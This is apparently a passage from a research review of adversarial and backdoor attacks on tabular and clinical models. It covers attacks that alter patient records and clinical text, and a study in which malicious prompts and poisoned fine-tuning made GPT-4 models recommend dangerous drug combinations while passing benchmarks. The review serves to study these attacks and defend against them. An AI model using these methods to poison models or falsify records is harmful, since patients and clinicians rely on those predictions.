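The study's headline success rate of 72% on "why" questions is for the ELMo model. The researchers raised the rate from 49.7% to 72.9% by querying that model while deleting words from the trigger, so the higher figure measures transfer followed by a query attack. Making the triggers on two copies of BiDAF instead of one usually raised success rates. On the ELMo model, success rose from 5.9% to 30.7% for "where" questions but fell from 31.4% to 24.8% for "when" questions.

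Song and colleagues also found that transfer varied. Natural triggers made on an LSTM, an older type of network, lowered BERT's accuracy by 51 percentage points on negative reviews but only 14 on positive ones. Like other attacks on images, universal perturbations transfer best between similar models. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, a perturbation that changed 92.5% of VGG-19's predictions changed 83.4% for the closely related VGG-16 and 35.4% for ResNet-152, which has a different architecture.

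The inference results may not generalise to more recent language models. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which optimised suffixes transferred poorly and inconsistently among 13 open models. Their own transfer tests all used Jev, so we don't know whether their suffixes would mislead another typed decision model.

### Universal edits to tables

A table row has no place for extra text, so a universal edit to a table is a fixed change to some of its columns. In the lender's model, sigmoid(2x₁ − x₂ − 0.1), lowering debt by 0.2 and raising income by 0.2 lowers the score by 0.6 for every applicant. The same edit therefore wins a loan for any refused applicant with a default probability below about 0.646, provided that both values can change by 0.2, which rules out lowering a reported debt of 0.1.

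Two studies of network traffic show that one edit can work on many rows even against a neural network, where the effect of an edit depends on the row. Neither study tampered with the training data. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, attacked an intrusion detector with a fixed edit to the columns that an attacker can change, and recalculated the columns that depend on them.

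The 2025 attack did better than FGSM and its iterative form, even though both make a separate edit for each row. Separate edits can always do at least as well as a universal one, because an attacker can choose the universal edit for every row. The result therefore suggests that FGSM and its iterative form fell well short of the best possible edits, perhaps because of the constraints.

Largely the same team improved the method in *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026). The attack starts with an edit of zero and goes through a sample of rows. Whenever the current edit fails on a row, the attack computes a gradient, adds a step in the columns it may change, and shortens the total edit if it exceeds the L2 budget. This is PGD with one edit shared by all rows instead of one per row. The gradient steers the edit towards pushing a row well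 past the decision boundary, because similar rows are then likely to cross it too.

Both attacks use the detector's gradients, so they don't show what a black-box attacker could achieve. Both also use the same public collection of network traffic, so a universal edit for patient records is possible but hasn't been demonstrated.

*CatBack* (Tajalli, Koffas and Picek, 2025) uses a backdoor trigger and is not a black-box version of these attacks, because the attacker alters the training data. Like them, it applies one edit to many rows, with reported success rates near 100% on models whose type the attacker doesn't know.

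The attack begins by turning categories into numbers according to how common they are:

r = (c_max − c) / (c_max − 1)

Here c is the number of rows in the category and c_max is the number in the most common one. If a hospital's data has 101 surgical patients, 51 medical patients and one burns patient, the wards become 0, 0.5 and 1. The attacker can now use gradients on every column and round each categorical value to the nearest real category. The attacker optimises the edit on their own model, applies it to 1% to 10% of the training rows and gives those rows the desired label. Someone else then trains a model on the altered data.

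In the black-box test, Tajalli and colleagues optimised the edit on TabNet, and the victim trained XGBoost. With 1% of the training rows poisoned, XGBoost assigned the attacker's label to between 93.6% and 100% of the altered rows across five datasets, and its accuracy on unaltered rows hardly changed. The attack works even though XGBoost has no gradient, because the victim trains the model on rows that contain the edit.

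CatBack optimises its edit against a clean model before poisoning the training data, so the edit might also work on a model that was never poisoned. The success rates don't show whether it does, because they come from models trained on poisoned rows. A tester could check by applying the same edit to rows given to an XGBoost model trained on the original data.

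## How vulnerable are models that read coded patient records?

An attack on a patient record needs somebody who can change the record and would gain from a wrong prediction. Hospitals and doctors in the United States often meet both conditions, because the codes they enter help determine what insurers pay them. Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, describe "upcoding", in which a provider picks the codes that bring in the most money. They expect insurers to start using models to confirm diagnoses before paying, which would give providers a reason to mislead those models.

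Finlayson and colleagues also suggest that an insurer might make patients look healthier to avoid paying for operations, and that a drug trial's sponsor might nudge its results towards approval. Access to care is another motive. Survival models predict how long a patient has until an event such as death or organ failure, and a hospital could use them to decide who gets an intensive-care bed first. Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues (2024) warn in *SurvAttack* that false entries could move a less urgent patient ahead of a critical one.

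Upcoding is well documented, but adversarial attacks on clinical models are not. Finlayson and colleagues call their scenarios hypothetical, and they tested PGD only on medical images. When Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues (2019) published *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* in March 2019, the Berkman Klein Center (2019), a Harvard research centre where two of them worked, wrote that adversarial examples had "yet to make a significant impact in the wild". Metz and Smith (2019) report Finlayson's view that people in health care already alter billing codes for money and that AI could make this worse. The attack studies below are all laboratory tests, and none reports a real attack.

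Some upcoding may not count as an adversarial attack. Finlayson and colleagues describe a provider who chooses codes that are each true but together bring an unusually high payment. Whether a model errs by approving that payment depends on the correct payment, which people may disagree about.

A weakness in clinical software could also last for years. In 2013, most hospitals still used the ICD-9 diagnosis codes, published in 1978, although their successor had been out since 1990.

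### Laboratory values and vital signs

In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked a model that predicts whether an intensive-care patient will die in hospital. They wanted to find the measurements where an error would do the most damage, so that staff could check them more carefully. The data came from MIMIC-III, a collection of records from one Boston hospital. Each of the 37,559 records covered 48 hours, with 6 vital signs, such as heart rate, and 13 laboratory values, such as sodium, for each hour.

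The attack is white-box and closely related to PGD. It repeats the update

X̃ₖ₊₁ = S( X̃ₖ − α · ∇J(X̃ₖ) )

- X̃ₖ is the altered record after k steps.
- J measures how far the model still prefers its original answer to the wrong one.
- α is the step size.
- S shrinks every change by a small amount λ and cancels any change smaller than λ.

S shrinks every change by up to λ at each step, whereas PGD shrinks a change only when it exceeds the budget. If λ is 0.02 and a gradient step has moved sodium by 0.05 and glucose by 0.01, S reduces the sodium change to 0.03 and cancels the glucose change. The attack therefore ends with a few altered values instead of hundreds of slightly altered ones. Sun and colleagues wanted this because changing many values at once could make a patient appear to have a new disease.

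Changing about 3% of the values (27 of 912) could make the model predict death for more than half of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive. No change exceeded 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Making the model predict survival for dying patients was harder, and that error is more likely to deprive someone of treatment.

The size of these changes in clinical terms depends on how Sun and colleagues cleaned the data. They replaced values far outside the usual range with earlier readings or the patient's average, so the scale from 0 to 1 covers fewer clinical units than it would with the raw data. If sodium ran from 130 to 150 mmol/L after cleaning, a change of 0.15 would be only 3 mmol/L. The extreme readings they replaced may also be the most informative ones in intensive care.

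The attack relied most on these measurements:

| Direction | Most susceptible measurements |
|---|---|
| Survivor made to look like a death | Sodium, carbon dioxide pressure (PaCO₂), bicarbonate |
| Death made to look like a survivor | Creatinine, sodium, lactate |

A measurement's score for each hour is the largest change the attack made to it in any patient, multiplied by the share of patients in whom the attack changed it. A measurement can therefore rank high because the attack had to change it a lot, which could equally mean that it is hard to exploit.

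Two of the measurements in the first row also can't vary freely. Chemistry ties them to the acidity of the blood, which is another of the 19 measurements:

pH = 6.1 + log₁₀( bicarbonate / (0.03 × PaCO₂) )

Blood pH depends on bicarbonate and PaCO₂. With a bicarbonate of 24 mmol/L and a PaCO₂ of 40 mmHg, the pH is 7.40. If an attacker raises only the PaCO₂ to 46 mmHg, the pH should fall to 7.34, so a record that still shows 7.40 is inconsistent. Sun and colleagues placed no strict constraints on their attack, so some of their altered records may have this problem. A tester who checked for it would have to allow some tolerance, because even real records fit the relationship only roughly when they contain hourly averages and filled-in values.

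Sun and colleagues didn't test a black-box version of their attack. With 912 numbers per record, estimating gradients by central differences would take 1,824 queries for each PGD step, or about 73,000 for 40 steps. Training a surrogate on MIMIC-III would avoid those queries, but the attack would then have to transfer to a model that another hospital may have trained on its own patients. *Susceptible temporal patterns discovery* also attacked MIMIC-III records, using a method called TSAttack that draws on the records' structure over time.

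### Diagnosis codes

Diagnosis codes are discrete, so an attacker can't change them by small amounts. *Longitudinal Adversarial Attack on Electronic Health Records Data* (An, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) introduced LAVA, a white-box attack on these codes. LAVA combines a saliency map, which shows how strongly each code affects the prediction, with an attention mechanism to choose which code to alter in which visit.

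*MedAttacker* (Ye, Luo and colleagues, 2021) uses queries instead of gradients. Its two-step attack needs the model's risk score, F, and changes a record by swapping codes.

**Choosing a position.** MedAttacker first scores each visit by how much it changes the prediction when added to the earlier visits:

contribution of visit t = F(visits 1 to t) − F(visits 1 to t − 1)

It then scores each code by deleting it from the full record V:

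saliency of code c = F(V) − F(V without c)

The attack converts the scores into probabilities. If three visits contribute 0.10, 0.18 and 0.12, the attack starts by choosing among them with probabilities of 0.25, 0.45 and 0.30. It then picks a code within the chosen visit in the same way.

To replace a code in a patient's record, MedAttacker tries up to ten others from the same diagnostic category and keeps the one that changes the model's score most. It uses the size of this change as a reward in reinforcement learning, so it is more likely to pick positions that led to large changes when it tries again. This lets it find combinations that a search that always picks the best-looking position could miss.

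Ye and colleagues tested MedAttacker on insurance claims, with separate datasets for predicting heart failure, kidney disease and dementia. Patients had about 40 visits on average, with four or five codes in each. The attack could use only 20 of a patient's visits and change at most five codes. The targets were Retain, a recurrent network, SAnD, a transformer, and HiTANet, which makes special use of the time between visits. These are the success rates as a share of the whole test set, including patients whom the models had already misclassified:

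| Attack and target | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random edits, average of the three models | 0.99% | 1.25% | 1.21% |
| PWWS, average | 10.52% | 14.33% | 14.91% |
| MedAttacker, average | 11.83% | 14.55% | 15.30% |
| MedAttacker on HiTANet | 23.05% | 21.89% | 26.83% |
| MedAttacker on Retain | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |
| MedAttacker on SAnD | 3.46% | 12.93% | 4.40% |

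Random edits almost never worked, so the models can tolerate a few arbitrary coding errors of this kind. Guided edits worked at least ten times as often. Reinforcement learning added much less than guidance did. MedAttacker, which uses it, did only slightly better than PWWS, a synonym attack designed for text that doesn't. On average, MedAttacker caused wrong predictions for 24 more patients than PWWS on heart failure, 4 more on kidney disease and 6 more on dementia, out of 1,431 to 1,848 patients. MedAttacker involves random choices, and the results don't include the spread over repeated runs, so the two smaller differences could be due to chance.

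Ye and colleagues recommend transformers because SAnD resisted the attack on heart failure and dementia. But SAnD was more vulnerable than Retain on kidney disease, so the results don't support preferring transformers in general.

The five-edit limit keeps the success rates low. For HiTANet on heart failure, allowing 15 edits raised the success rate from 23.05% to 30.52%. Keeping the limit at five but allowing those edits anywhere in up to 40 visits raised it to 31.33%. Access to more of the record therefore helped the attack slightly more than three times as many edits did, which is a reason to limit how much of a patient's history any one person can alter.

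### How does MedAttacker compare with LAVA?

The comparison with LAVA covers only Retain:

| Attack on Retain | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAVA (white-box) | 12.34% | 10.85% | 11.39% |
| MedAttacker (black-box) | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |

MedAttacker reached 73% of LAVA's success rate on heart failure and 81% on kidney disease, but beat LAVA on dementia. This may be because MedAttacker tests each code swap on the model, while LAVA uses gradients, which only estimate the effect of swapping a whole code, as with HotFlip's word swaps. PWWS also tests its swaps, and it too beat LAVA on dementia, with a success rate of 14.26%. Ye and colleagues suggest instead that the small dementia dataset led to inaccurate gradients. This seems less likely, because a white-box attacker computes the trained model's gradient directly, however little data the model was trained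 on.

### The cost of the search, and an altered history

Ye and colleagues limit the number of edits but report no query count. A patient with 20 visits, at 4.24 codes per visit, has about 85 codes. Scoring the visits takes about 20 queries and scoring the codes takes about 85, so the first pass needs about 105. Each later attempt takes up to 50 more queries to test ten substitutes at each of five positions. A search with 100 attempts would need up to about 5,100 queries per patient, though storing earlier answers could save some.

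Not everyone with a motive could run such a search. A hospital that uses the model can query it freely and may see the scores. A clinic that sends claims to an insurer would have to submit more than a hundred versions of one patient's history just to finish the first pass, and might learn only whether the insurer pays. MedAttacker needs scores, so it would have to be changed to work with payment decisions alone.

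In one example, three substitutions lowered HiTANet's heart failure score from 0.70 to 0.33, and the model no longer predicted the disease:

| Visit | Original code | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 305.00, alcohol abuse | 303.93, alcohol dependence in remission |
| 5 | 724.2, low back pain | 723.8, a neck syndrome |
| 5 | 496, chronic airway obstruction | 491.8, a form of chronic bronchitis |

Ye and colleagues argue that the altered record still looks reasonable because each substitute code belongs to the same category as the original. The codes in the last row are close in meaning. But visits 3 and 4 still list alcohol abuse, so the altered record shows remission at visit 2 and abuse at the next two visits. The patient could have relapsed, but a doctor reading the whole record might question the remission entry. Checking each code against its category doesn't catch contradictions between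 visits.

### Survival models

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues attacked models that predict the time until a patient develops acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Their data covered 77,809 hospital patients, with an average of 66 diagnosis and drug codes each. About 84% of the patients were censored, meaning their records ended without an observed kidney injury. The researchers attacked the records of 3,549 patients, 2,984 censored and 565 with an observed injury.

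SurvAttack can remove, replace or add codes. To find codes to add, it looks for close relatives of the codes already in the record and keeps those that often occur together with them. It ranks the possible edits by a score:

score = ΔF · exp(λ · similarity)

ΔF is the change in predicted survival time, similarity measures how close the altered record is to the original, and λ is a constant that weights similarity. An edit that changes the prediction a lot ranks lower if it also changes the record a lot. The attack applies the edits in order until the prediction reaches a target or the similarity falls below 0.90.

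The c-index measures the damage. It is 1 if a model ranks all comparable pairs of patients correctly, about 0.5 if it guesses and 0 if it gets every pair the wrong way round. These are the results when the attack altered all 3,549 records:

| Model | No attack | Random edits | Adapted PWWS | SurvAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoxCC | 0.7107 | 0.6405 | 0.0980 | 0.0841 |
| DeepSurv | 0.6934 | 0.5636 | 0.0738 | 0.0569 |
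| N-MTLR | 0.6242 | 0.4747 | 0.2783 | 0.0588 |
| DeepHit | 0.6527 | 0.3318 | 0.0794 | 0.0688 |

Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues describe the drop in DeepSurv's c-index as a "63.56% reduction". The absolute difference is 0.6365, so the figure seems to be in percentage points, with a slight misprint. Relative to the original c-index, the reduction is 91.8%.

A c-index of 0.0569 means that the model's ranking of patients is almost perfectly inverted, not that the model has lost all information about them. Reversing the attacked ranking would give a c-index of about 0.943, far better than the 0.6934 that DeepSurv achieved without an attack. The extra accuracy comes from the attack, which uses the patients' true survival times.

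Suppose three patients develop kidney injury after 1, 3 and 5 years, and the model predicts 2, 3 and 6 years. All three pairs are in the right order. The attacker starts with the patient who has the longest true time and lowers that prediction to 2.5. The next patient's prediction is already higher, at 3, so it can stay. Finally, the attacker raises the first patient's prediction to 3.5:

| True time | Prediction before | Prediction after |
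|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 | 3.5 |
| 3 years | 3 | 3 |
| 5 years | 6 | 2.5 |

The c-index falls from 1 to 0, but the attacker could plan this only by knowing the true order. (Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues write that they process these patients from shortest to longest survival. That would put them in the right order, so they presumably did the opposite.)

For censored patients, the attack lowers the predicted time as far as it can. This requires knowing which patients will have no observed injury, which is also unknown when a hospital uses the model. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues argue that an attacker might know who is urgent from a doctor's judgement or an earlier analysis. Such knowledge would be much less accurate than the true outcomes, and they didn't test the attack with it.

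When the test set contained only patients with an observed injury, SurvAttack lowered DeepSurv's c-index from 0.5504 to 0.4126 and CoxCC's from 0.5485 to 0.4552. Both models were close to guessing before the attack and somewhat worse than guessing after it. Most of the drop in c-index on the full test set therefore came from pairs of one censored and one observed patient, which can number up to 1.7 million, compared with about 159,000 pairs of observed patients.

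The c-indexes of N-MTLR and DeepHit fell to about 0.06 even on observed patients alone. However, for each model, the published c-index before the attack is the same to four decimals for observed patients as for all patients. That is unlikely for two different groups, so one of the figures may be an error.

### Are SurvAttack's edits subtle?

The effect on a single patient matters more to somebody who wants an earlier bed. One patient had 44 codes over five visits. SurvAttack removed two, replaced four and added five, and CoxCC's predicted survival time fell from 6.032 to 4.318, making the patient look more urgent. After these 11 edits, the similarity was still 0.96. By comparison, MedAttacker is limited to five swaps, about 6% of the codes it can reach.

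SurvAttack added code 410, a heart attack, more often than any other code, in 12.4% of attacks. Because the attack adds only codes related to those already in the record, these patients probably already had another heart diagnosis. A false heart attack is still a large change to a medical history, and a clinician who knows the patient might spot it at once. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues cite research that found a 2.6-fold higher risk of acute kidney injury after a heart attack, so it is reasonable for a model's prediction to change when the code is added.

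The similarity measure also makes the attack less black-box, because it comes from a neural network that researchers had already trained to predict survival from health records. An outsider would need a similar network, statistics on which codes occur together and the predicted survival time for each query. SurvAttack took about 18 seconds per attack on a workstation with a graphics card, or nearly 18 hours for all 3,549 patients. The study gives no query count, but deleting each of an average patient's 66 codes once would take 66 queries, before any additions or replacements.

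The attacks edited recent entries the most. SurvAttack made 63% of its additions and about half of its removals in the last of five visits, and the attack by Sun and colleagues also tended to change the latest hours. This is consistent with models giving more weight to recent information. But the last visit may also contain most of the codes, as it did for the patient above (34 of 44), in which case even random edits would often fall there.

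### Tests on measurements since 2025

More recent work on numeric measurements does not include the most obvious black-box test, which is to run PGD on hourly hospital readings using a surrogate or estimated gradients. *Enforcing Fundamental Relations via Adversarial Attacks on Input Parameter Correlations* (2025) attacks the relations between inputs, and one of its models predicts death from MIMIC-IV, a newer edition of the MIMIC records. The model takes two inputs for each vital sign, one for whether it was measured during the stay and one for its value.

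This encoding adds another rule for a feasible row. If PGD changes a heart rate that the record marks as unmeasured, the row becomes inconsistent. Patterns of missing values can also trigger a backdoor, as Joe, Park and colleagues (2022) showed in *Exploiting Missing Value Patterns for a Backdoor Attack on Machine Learning Models*, but the attacker must first poison the training data.

Simonetto and colleagues ran CAPGD on real intensive-care measurements, but the data had one row per patient, so the attack didn't have to produce a believable sequence of readings.

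A newer study used a sequence but invented the patients. Alshudukhi and Tariq (2026), in *A Blockchain-Enabled Federated Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Secure Wearable Biosensor-Based Health Monitoring*, trained a model to detect abnormal records from vital signs and clinical text, all of it synthetic. They attacked the vital signs with FGSM, the single-step version of PGD, and accuracy didn't fall at all:

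| Change to the test data | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 99.2% |
| FGSM on the vital signs | 99.2% |
| 30% of the vital signs missing | 99.2% |
| Vital signs in reverse order | 99.2% |
| Clinical text delayed or mismatched | 92.3% |
| Clinical text corrupted | 65.9% |

This may be because FGSM changed the vital signs but not the text, which the model seems to rely on most. In the other rows, the model kept its accuracy even with nearly a third of the vital signs missing, but lost a third of its accuracy when the text was corrupted.

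Alshudukhi and Tariq warn against treating the result as evidence of clinical robustness, because they used thresholds to define the abnormal labels. Suppose a record is abnormal when the heart rate is above 100. Most of the invented patients may have rates so far from 100 that a small change can't move them past it. If an attacker lowers a rate from 104 to 98, the correct label changes too. Whether a real patient dies or recovers doesn't depend on a single threshold, and many patients with similar readings have different outcomes.

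Synthetic data therefore can't show how many real patients are close enough to a model's decision boundary for a small false entry to change the prediction, or whether such an entry would stand out among the gaps, delays and measurement errors in a real ward's records. Alshudukhi and Tariq call for validation on real data such as MIMIC. A useful version of that test would replace FGSM with PGD, enforce relations such as the one between pH, bicarbonate and PaCO₂, and attack a model that can't rely on text instead.

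## How vulnerable are models that read clinical text?

Doctors often write clinical notes in a hurry, so the notes contain more typing errors and unusual acronyms than ordinary documents (Raja and Tuwani, 2020, *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*). *SoK* (2024), a review of security risks in healthcare AI, also describes misspellings and abbreviations as common. An attacker's typo can therefore pass for a doctor's, and a hospital can't simply reject badly spelled notes.

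Suppose a note reads "Pt has dysphagia". Replacing "Pt" with "Patient" is harmless, and a model that changes its answer has made an error. Replacing "dysphagia" (difficulty swallowing) with "dysphasia" (difficulty with speech) changes only one letter, but it gives the patient a different diagnosis, so the model should change its answer. Other features of clinical text also allow both kinds of edit:

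| Feature | Harmless edit | Edit that changes the meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Abbreviations | "SOB" to "shortness of breath" | "MS" to "mitral stenosis" when the doctor meant multiple sclerosis |
| Misspellings | "pneumonia" to "pnuemonia" | "dysphagia" to "dysphasia" |
| Negation | "no sign of stroke" to "no evidence of stroke" | "no sign of stroke" to "sign of stroke" |
| Drug names | "ibuprofen" to "ibuprofin" | "Lodine" (a painkiller) to "iodine" |
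| Synonyms | "heart attack" to "myocardial infarction" | "heart attack" to "cardiac arrest" |

A limit on the number of changed letters or words would allow most of the edits in both columns.

### Typos and automatic ICD coding

Automatic coding models read a discharge summary and predict its ICD codes, a job that takes a human coder 25 to 43 minutes per patient. Hospitals write these summaries, so a hospital that wanted to upcode could try to mislead the model.

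An early study, *How Robust is Your Automatic Diagnosis Model?* (2019), reported that its white-box and black-box attacks easily altered the diagnoses that models predicted from MIMIC-III notes. Raja and Tuwani then attacked a convolutional network that predicts the 50 most common ICD-9 codes from MIMIC-III discharge summaries. Their white-box attack adds one typo at a time:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss for every word.
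2. Choose the word with the largest gradient.
3. List every typo of that word that inserts, deletes or swaps characters, or hits a neighbouring key.
4. Keep the typo that lowers the model's score the most.
5. Repeat with a different word until the budget runs out.

The score is top-5 precision, the share of the model's five highest-ranked codes that are correct. These are the averages over 1,725 summaries:

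| How the attack chose words | No typos | 10 typos | 20 typos | 30 typos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 0.62 | 0.549 | 0.462 | 0.377 |
| At random | 0.62 | 0.592 | 0.574 | 0.567 |

With 30 guided typos, about 2% of an average summary, the model got about two of its top five codes right instead of three. The same number of typos in random words had about a fifth of that effect. Ordinary typing errors would probably do less, because the random attack still tests every typo of each chosen word and keeps the most damaging one.

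The network's vocabulary probably explains much of the damage. Raja and Tuwani replaced every word that appeared fewer than three times in the training notes with a single unknown-word marker. A misspelled "tracheostomy" usually becomes that marker, so the typo in effect deletes the word. Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, found a similar pattern in a model that sorts pathology reports by cancer type. They misspelled a few cancer names in four ways, such as deleting one letter or scrambling all the letters. The model's F1 score fell from 0.962 to 0.923 with each kind of misspelling.

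Newer language models split an unknown word into pieces instead of discarding it. Raja and Tuwani expect typos to harm these models too, but they didn't test any. They also don't report any check by human coders, although most of the misspelled words in their examples are easy to read.

The attack lowers precision without aiming for any particular code. A hospital that wanted higher payments would need a targeted attack that adds a profitable code. Without gradients, the hospital would also need another way to choose the words, and deleting each word in turn would take about 1,400 queries for an average summary.

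### Swapping medical words

General word-substitution attacks handle medical names badly because they replace one word at a time and many names span several words. *BBAEG* (Mondal, 2021) is a score-based attack that replaces drug and disease names with synonyms from medical databases and uses BERT to suggest substitutes for other words. If no synonym works, it tries misspellings and then writes numbers as words.

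The target models classify texts by whether they mention an adverse drug event. One sentence describes a patient taking clozapine, an antipsychotic. BBAEG replaces the drug's name with its Latin form, "clozapinum", while the general-purpose attack BAE replaces it with "hydrochloride". BAE's version no longer names a drug that could have caused harm, so a model that stops reporting an adverse drug event may be correct.

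These are the accuracies of four of the six models on one of Mondal's two datasets:

| Model | No attack | TextFooler | BAE | BBAEG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85% | 59% | 60% | 54% |
| RoBERTa | 86% | 75% | 74% | 70% |
| BioBERT | 87% | 51% | 48% | 45% |
| ClinicalBERT | 81% | 54% | 58% | 50% |

The BBAEG attack reduced accuracy the most in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. RoBERTa was much more robust than BioBERT and ClinicalBERT, even though it had no extra training on biomedical or clinical text and they did.

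Mondal also had two biomedical experts label 100 altered texts from each attack on each dataset. On the dataset in the table, they agreed with the original label for 90% of BBAEG's texts, 84% of BAE's and 78% of TextFooler's. If every disagreement means that the attack changed the correct label, BERT's real loss of accuracy is about 28 percentage points under BBAEG instead of 31, and about 20 under TextFooler instead of 26. These corrections may be too large, because the experts might also have disagreed with some labels of unaltered texts, and Mondal does not report how often.

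Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Improving the robustness and accuracy of biomedical language models through adversarial training*, covered more tasks, including classifying sentences from research abstracts and judging whether two clinical sentences mean the same thing. They attacked four biomedical models with HotFlip, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler. Character edits lowered performance by an average of 21 percentage points and word edits by 18.9. Training on a mixture of original and attacked texts improved robustness by 11.3 points and performance on unaltered texts by 2.4. These averages combine accuracy, F1 scores and correlations, so they can't be converted into a number of wrong answers.

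All these results are mainly of historical interest. The models are tiny by today's standards (BioBERT has 110 million parameters), and the success rates don't show how a current language model would handle the same edits.

### Publication types under altered topics

In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations*, Ming, Menke and colleagues (2026) altered 33,205 test records for a classifier that reads records of published papers instead of clinical notes. It labels papers as, for example, case reports or randomised trials. These labels describe how researchers did a study, so changing the disease or drug in a record usually leaves the correct label the same.

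In the harshest test, a program replaced all the drugs, diseases, body parts, genes, places and bodily functions it recognised with others of the same kind. In one example, colorectal cancer became an advanced bladder cancer. The program then randomly deleted, inserted or swapped words. The attack success rate is the share of correctly predicted labels that the classifier lost after these edits:

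| Training | Attack success rate | F1, original records | F1, altered records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.41% | 0.668 | 0.573 |
| Masking | 20.55% | 0.668 | 0.601 |
| Domain-adversarial | 25.31% | 0.671 | 0.576 |
| Both | 19.94% | 0.671 | 0.604 |

Masking replaces the medical names in half of the training records with markers for their type, such as "disorder". Domain-adversarial training adds a second classifier to predict a paper's topic from the main model's internal representation, and trains the main model to make that prediction harder. Despite its name, it doesn't use adversarial examples. Used alone, it hardly changed the success rate, but the two methods together prevented about a fifth of the losses.

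Nobody chose these edits to mislead the classifier or queried it while making them, so they are not an attack in the strict sense. A search would probably find more damaging edits. Some of the errors may not be real, however. Random deletion can remove a word such as "randomised", leaving too little evidence for the original label, and Ming and colleagues describe no human check.

Hiding the topic can also remove useful evidence. Ming and colleagues note that a phrase like "a 45-year-old man" strongly suggests a case report, and case reports were among the types whose scores fell most in every version of the model.

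### Attackers who control the prompt or the training

The attacks described so far change the text that a model reads. *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tests two attacks that leave the patient's note unchanged. Both require control of the system around the note, which someone who can only falsify the note doesn't have. In the first, a third party that runs a medical assistant adds a malicious instruction to the prompt, which users can't see. In the second, the attacker fine-tunes a model on harmful answers and passes it on to others.

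The study used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, which GPT-4 first shortened from an average of 4,042 tokens to 696. It used 1,000 of them for fine-tuning and 200 for testing. These are the shares of test notes for which GPT-4 and GPT-4o made each recommendation:

| Recommendation | Model | No attack | Malicious prompt | Malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | GPT-4 | 100.0% | 4.0% | 2.5% |
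| COVID-19 vaccine | GPT-4o | 88.1% | 6.5% | 20.4% |
| Dangerous drug combination | GPT-4 | 0.5% | 80.6% | 77.1% |
| Dangerous drug combination | GPT-4o | 1.0% | 61.2% | 60.2% |
| MRI scan | GPT-4 | 24.9% | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| MRI scan | GPT-4o | 29.9% | 93.5% | 97.0% |

A third GPT model, GPT-3.5-turbo, was used only to test the effect of the amount of poisoned training data. More poisoned samples generally made the models more harmful. The GPT versions all date from the first half of 2024, so newer models may behave differently.

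The malicious prompts contained direct requests for the harmful recommendations, so the results mainly measure how readily a model follows instructions from whoever writes its prompt. They don't show whether a misleading sentence in a patient's note would have the same effect.

Ordinary benchmarks might not reveal a poisoned model. Yang and colleagues compared clean and poisoned fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on three sets of medical exam and research questions, and most scores differed by less than four percentage points. The largest gap was on one set of research questions, where the model trained to recommend dangerous drugs scored 61.2% and its clean counterpart scored 67.7%.

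Rewording the prompt before it reached the model lowered the attack success rate on GPT-4o by an average of 33 percentage points for malicious prompts and 43 for malicious fine-tuning. But when the attacker fine-tuned GPT-4o on reworded prompts too, rewording lowered the rate by only about 10 points.

The models also disagreed widely without any attack. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for 8.0% of the patients and GPT-4 for all of them.

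### Errors without an attacker

A robustness test also needs to measure how often a model fails when nobody is trying to mislead it. In *Performance of Large Language Models Under Input Variability in Health Care Applications*, Joshi, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT model, a Llama model and BlueBERT on text with added typos, removed words or words replaced by others that sound alike, such as "decease" for "disease". They tested each model on up to three tasks: judging the sentiment of tweets, sorting medical abstracts by disease and answering questions about medical notes.

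In 151 of 270 comparisons, performance improved or fell by less than 5%. It fell further in 104, and in 15 the drop was catastrophic, meaning that the model lost at least about half of its original performance. These 270 comparisons are not separate experiments, because Joshi and colleagues counted each one three or four times, using different measures of performance. With one measure per experiment, there are 72:

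| Change to the text | Improved or stable | Worse | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typos | 15 | 9 | 0 |
| Sound-alike words | 17 | 7 | 0 |
| Missing words | 8 | 12 | 4 |

Performance fell by more than 5% in 32 of the 72 experiments (44%) with no attacker involved. Missing words did the most harm, probably because a reader can often guess a misspelled word but not an absent one. Some of the changes were much heavier than ordinary carelessness would cause, with up to half of the words missing or typos in up to half of the characters.

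Some of the improvements in score are not real gains. In one example, the model classified an abstract about gallbladder cancer as a neoplasm, but the dataset labeled it as a digestive disease. When typos hid the words for cancer, the model switched to the dataset's label. Both labels fit gallbladder cancer, so the typos raised the score by hiding relevant information.

The 44% counts experiments, not patients, so it can't be subtracted from an attack success rate as a baseline. A fair comparison would test the same model on the same notes, with equal numbers of guided and unguided edits. Raja and Tuwani came close to this with their random typos, but they used a much older type of model.

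### Universal triggers on clinical notes

We know of no study that has searched for a universal trigger on clinical notes. The closest test is by Fatehi and colleagues, who added the same word to all 1,272 pathology reports in their test set. Wallace and colleagues find triggers with a model's gradients, but these words were simply names of cancer types, which an attacker could guess from the task. These are the model's F1 scores with the word at the end of each report:

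| Copies added | "breast" | "sarcoma" | "lymphoma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.962 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.952 | 0.952 |
| 3 | 0.234 | 0.759 | 0.793 |
| 5 | 0.149 | 0.616 | 0.682 |
| 20 | 0.149 | 0.616 | 0.682 |

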